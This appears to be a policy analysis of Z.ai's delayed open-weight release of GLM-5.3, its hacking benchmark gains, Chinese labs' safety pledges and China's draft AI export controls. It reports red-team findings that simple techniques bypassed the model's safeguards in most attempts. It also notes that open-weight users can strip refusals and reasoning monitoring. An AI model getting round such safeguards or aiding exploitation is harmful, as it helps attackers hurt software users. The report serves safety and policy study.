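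GLM-5.3 is the June model GLM-5.2 with more training on practical tasks. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Its score rose from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in software, and from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored higher on ExploitBench, at 78.0.

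Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. But the company had not intended such a large gain in the model's ability to exploit them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* in the newsletter The Batch.

Outside experts had used the model to look for software flaws before the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security firms, including Qi An-Xin and a Tencent laboratory. Tencent and Qi An-Xin have also signed the Chinese pledge. The researchers and firms together confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Their work showed that the model could find vulnerabilities, but it did not show how easily a criminal could get the model to help.

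Z.ai also held back access through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. But subscribers to its coding service, which costs from $18 a month, could use GLM-5.3 from the first day. This was less risky than releasing the weights openly, because the company could monitor those users and block suspicious requests, but Z.ai was still selling the model before it had finished assessing it. The Chinese pledge commits signatories to red-teaming before every release, and Z.ai has not published enough about its earlier tests to show whether it had done that by 14 August.

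Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it spent the extra time on comprehensive safety evaluation.

Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the day it announced the model. That was 26 August, although *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the date as the 27th. Z.ai may have judged the smaller model less dangerous, but it has never published the risk thresholds it promised at Seoul, so outsiders cannot tell why it delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks but not GLM-5.3-Flash.

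### What the extra tests changed

Z.ai has published very little about what it learned in those two weeks. The model card gives scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety evaluation. It does not list the attacks testers tried, the weaknesses they found or the changes Z.ai made. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

Later tests suggest that the two-week delay did not make GLM-5.3 hard to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques never worked against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. They also did not compare GLM-5.3's safeguards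 before and after the delay, so the safeguards may have been even weaker before it.

Many safeguards are difficult to keep when a model's weights are open. On its own service, Z.ai screens requests and monitors the model's reasoning, but someone who runs the model on their own computers can leave out both. They can also avoid the promised restriction of the most sensitive functions to verified users. Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model after the weights were public. Z.ai could therefore use two more weeks of testing to learn how dangerous the model was, but the testing could do much less to make the open version safe.

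Z.ai added a safety clause to GLM-5.3's licence. A company that offers AI models as a service and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. The clause affects large cloud companies but not small criminal groups, which would ignore a licence. It also gives Z.ai some control over its biggest potential competitors in selling access to the model, so its purpose may be partly commercial.

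The delay could also have given software makers time to repair the flaws GLM-5.3 had found. Two weeks is short for this, since security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw. But Z.ai may have reported many of the flaws earlier. Defenders had also had access to stronger tools for some time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks but only matched closed models from about half a year earlier.

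Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to Z.ai's model. Lambert considers this a point against banning open models. It is fairly weak evidence less than six weeks after the release, because victims often discover attacks late and may never learn which model the attacker used. If they do trace an attack to GLM-5.3, Z.ai will be unable to recall the model. The model card has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

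### How much the delay cost Z.ai

Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI, and announced its successor 59 days later, so a two-week wait was almost a quarter of the time between the two models. Lambert estimates in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai normally takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this speed is probably the main reason Chinese labs appear so close to American labs.

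But Z.ai kept selling access during those two weeks, so developers who wanted GLM-5.3 before the open release had to pay for it. Announcing that the model was powerful enough to be dangerous was also good advertising to customers. Interconnects notes that benchmark results directly affect Z.ai's share price. The delay probably reduced adoption somewhat, but much less than cancelling the open release would have.

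Anthropic released a similar model more restrictively, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to approved organisations. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues could still describe GLM-5.3 as a new source of such capabilities for attackers. In their tests, according to Blanco, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic could wait more easily because it does not depend on open weights to attract users.

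Z.ai's conduct therefore shows that a Chinese signatory will accept a short delay, but it is weak evidence of whether Z.ai would keep its Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous.

### DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot

DeepSeek released the weights of V3.2 in December 2025, a year after signing the Chinese pledge. Critics say it did so without documented safety tests, and DeepSeek's paper on the model supports them. The paper describes "human alignment" as part of the training and reports results in mathematics, coding and agent tasks, but none from safety tests. The limitations it lists are narrower knowledge, inefficiently long answers and weaker performance on complex tasks.

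DeepSeek may still have tested V3.2, since it had published a safety evaluation long after a model's release before. It released R1 in January 2025, but people who downloaded the model had no safety evaluation from DeepSeek until September, when one appeared with the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, similar to an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with an external filter.

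The missing tests do not clearly breach the Chinese pledge, which lets companies keep results private. But the pledge also promises to inform the public of risks. DeepSeek's paper discusses only the model's performance problems, so the company did little to keep that promise unless it disclosed risks elsewhere.

A later DeepSeek model is a closer comparison to GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model card includes a version of DeepSeek-V4 Pro labelled 0813, apparently for 13 August, the day before Z.ai's announcement. It scored 83.3 on CyberGym, 1.2 points below GLM-5.3. DeepSeek had probably not publicly announced a safety delay for any version of V4 before then, since Wagner called Z.ai's delay a first. But CyberGym measures only the ability to find flaws, and DeepSeek may have had less reason to worry about its model's ability to exploit them.

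ByteDance, whose cloud business signed the Chinese pledge, has set up a safety department, a step towards the specialised team that the pledge asks for. The department costs money, but ByteDance can run it without giving up a launch. Giving the department the power to stop a release would be much stronger evidence of commitment, and seeing it use that power over a product team's objections would be stronger still.

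Moonshot AI has limited the help its Kimi models give with offensive hacking, though it signed neither the Chinese pledge nor the Seoul commitments. A company may restrict its models without having promised to, either to avoid trouble with regulators or customers or because its staff think it is right. Signatories have the same reasons, so when one acts cautiously, it may be doing what it would have done without signing.

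Moonshot's limits have the same weakness as Z.ai's, because users can remove refusals from an open-weight model. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, and it scored 32% on ExploitBench. The Batch reports that the model achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice, in none of the 41 tasks. The leading closed models achieved it in about 20 with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 was therefore less dangerous than those models mainly because it was less capable.

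### What caused Z.ai to wait

Z.ai's decision could have come from its own judgement, its promises, an instruction from the government, pressure from abroad, or a combination of these.

| Possible cause | What supports it | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own judgement | The company gave this reason, and its model's hacking scores had jumped | An internal test report or risk limit from before 14 August |
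| The pledges | Z.ai signed both, and the Chinese one asks for "appropriate" measures for open models | Internal documents that cite a pledge as the reason |
| Government instruction | Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access with Z.ai | A written notice, a leak, or similar delays at other Chinese companies |
| Foreign pressure | Washington was considering rules for open models | Records of contact with American officials or customers before the announcement |

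The best-supported explanation for the delay is Z.ai's own judgement. In a statement quoted by Interconnects, the company said the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks", meaning they help both defenders and attackers, and that it was "therefore taking a staged approach to release". Z.ai became more cautious when its model became much better at attacks, which fits this explanation. The judgement may have been commercial as well as ethical, since Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos and presented GLM-5.3 as an open alternative to Mythos.

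The pledges cannot explain the delay on their own, because both already applied when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. They may still have had some influence, since "appropriate" measures would be stricter for a more dangerous model, and a company that had promised to test its models may have had staff ready to do so. But neither pledge appears in Z.ai's quoted statement or the Reuters report, and a company that wanted credit for keeping a promise would have had good reason to mention it.

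The evidence that the government told Z.ai to delay GLM-5.3 is circumstantial, and too weak to credit the state with the delay. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials had held closed-door talks since June about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Z.ai took part, along with Alibaba and ByteDance. Officials could have asked for a delay informally, but no source reports that they did. The talks were about limiting foreign access, yet Z.ai let anyone in the world download GLM-5.3 two weeks later.

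Foreign pressure is also a plausible reason for the delay. Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration seemed to be considering how to regulate open models. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) describes a White House plan to make countries choose between American and Chinese AI. Z.ai wanted Western developers to use its models, so it had reason to look responsible to them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with strong hacking abilities, but only on 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced the delay.

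Z.ai's next release will provide better evidence. If Z.ai again waits before publishing a more capable model, even with a rival about to overtake it, caution is probably part of how the company works. If several Chinese companies start delaying similar models at the same time, it becomes more likely that they are following a common instruction.

### The export controls of October 2026

Whatever role the government played in August, it soon sought more control over which AI technology leaves China. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. Companies immediately had to start registering certain transfers abroad, while the draft remained open for public comment until 15 November.

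China's draft export controls include a ban on technology for generating malicious code and restrictions on technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse such as attacks on important infrastructure.

Other controls protect secrets and China's technological position. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work. Exporting design technology for some advanced AI chips would require a licence. The draft also covers solar cells, where China leads the market and the danger of misuse is small. Cui Fan,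 a trade scholar quoted in the article, says such updates help stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry also spoke of a risk of "losing control over technologies". In context, this refers to technology spreading improperly, not to an AI system escaping human control.

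The controls' effect on open weights is less clear. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover deploying models abroad if the models contain restricted technology. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, so GLM-5.3 itself would presumably stay available. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing, which suggests that the ministry wants at least some say over new releases. Officials would still have to decide whether the ability to find vulnerabilities makes a general model such as GLM-5.3, which has many other skills, a restricted technology.

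If they decided that it did, a Chinese company might need permission to publish the weights of its next model. The state could then require a safety test first, much as the CAC can refuse to register a chatbot. The draft's reported terms do not include such a test, so an official could approve a dangerous model because it would win foreign users, or block a harmless one because it contained a valuable training method.

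Under the exemption for access over the internet, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. This is consistent with either safety or strategy as the main motive. A regulator might allow such access to limit misuse, since the developer can monitor users and cut them off, or to avoid losing technology, since users never receive the weights.

The draft controls apply only to exports, so a company could give the same weights to customers inside China without a licence. A rule meant mainly to prevent AI-assisted attacks would have to cover those customers too. The draft therefore seems mostly strategic, with a real but narrower concern about cyberattacks on China.

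Tighter controls could also make Chinese safety promises harder to check. According to Gradient Flow, the officials in the closed-door talks considered keeping the most capable future models inside China. If China withheld the weights but allowed online access, foreign testers could still query a model, but they could not remove its filters to measure what it could do without them.
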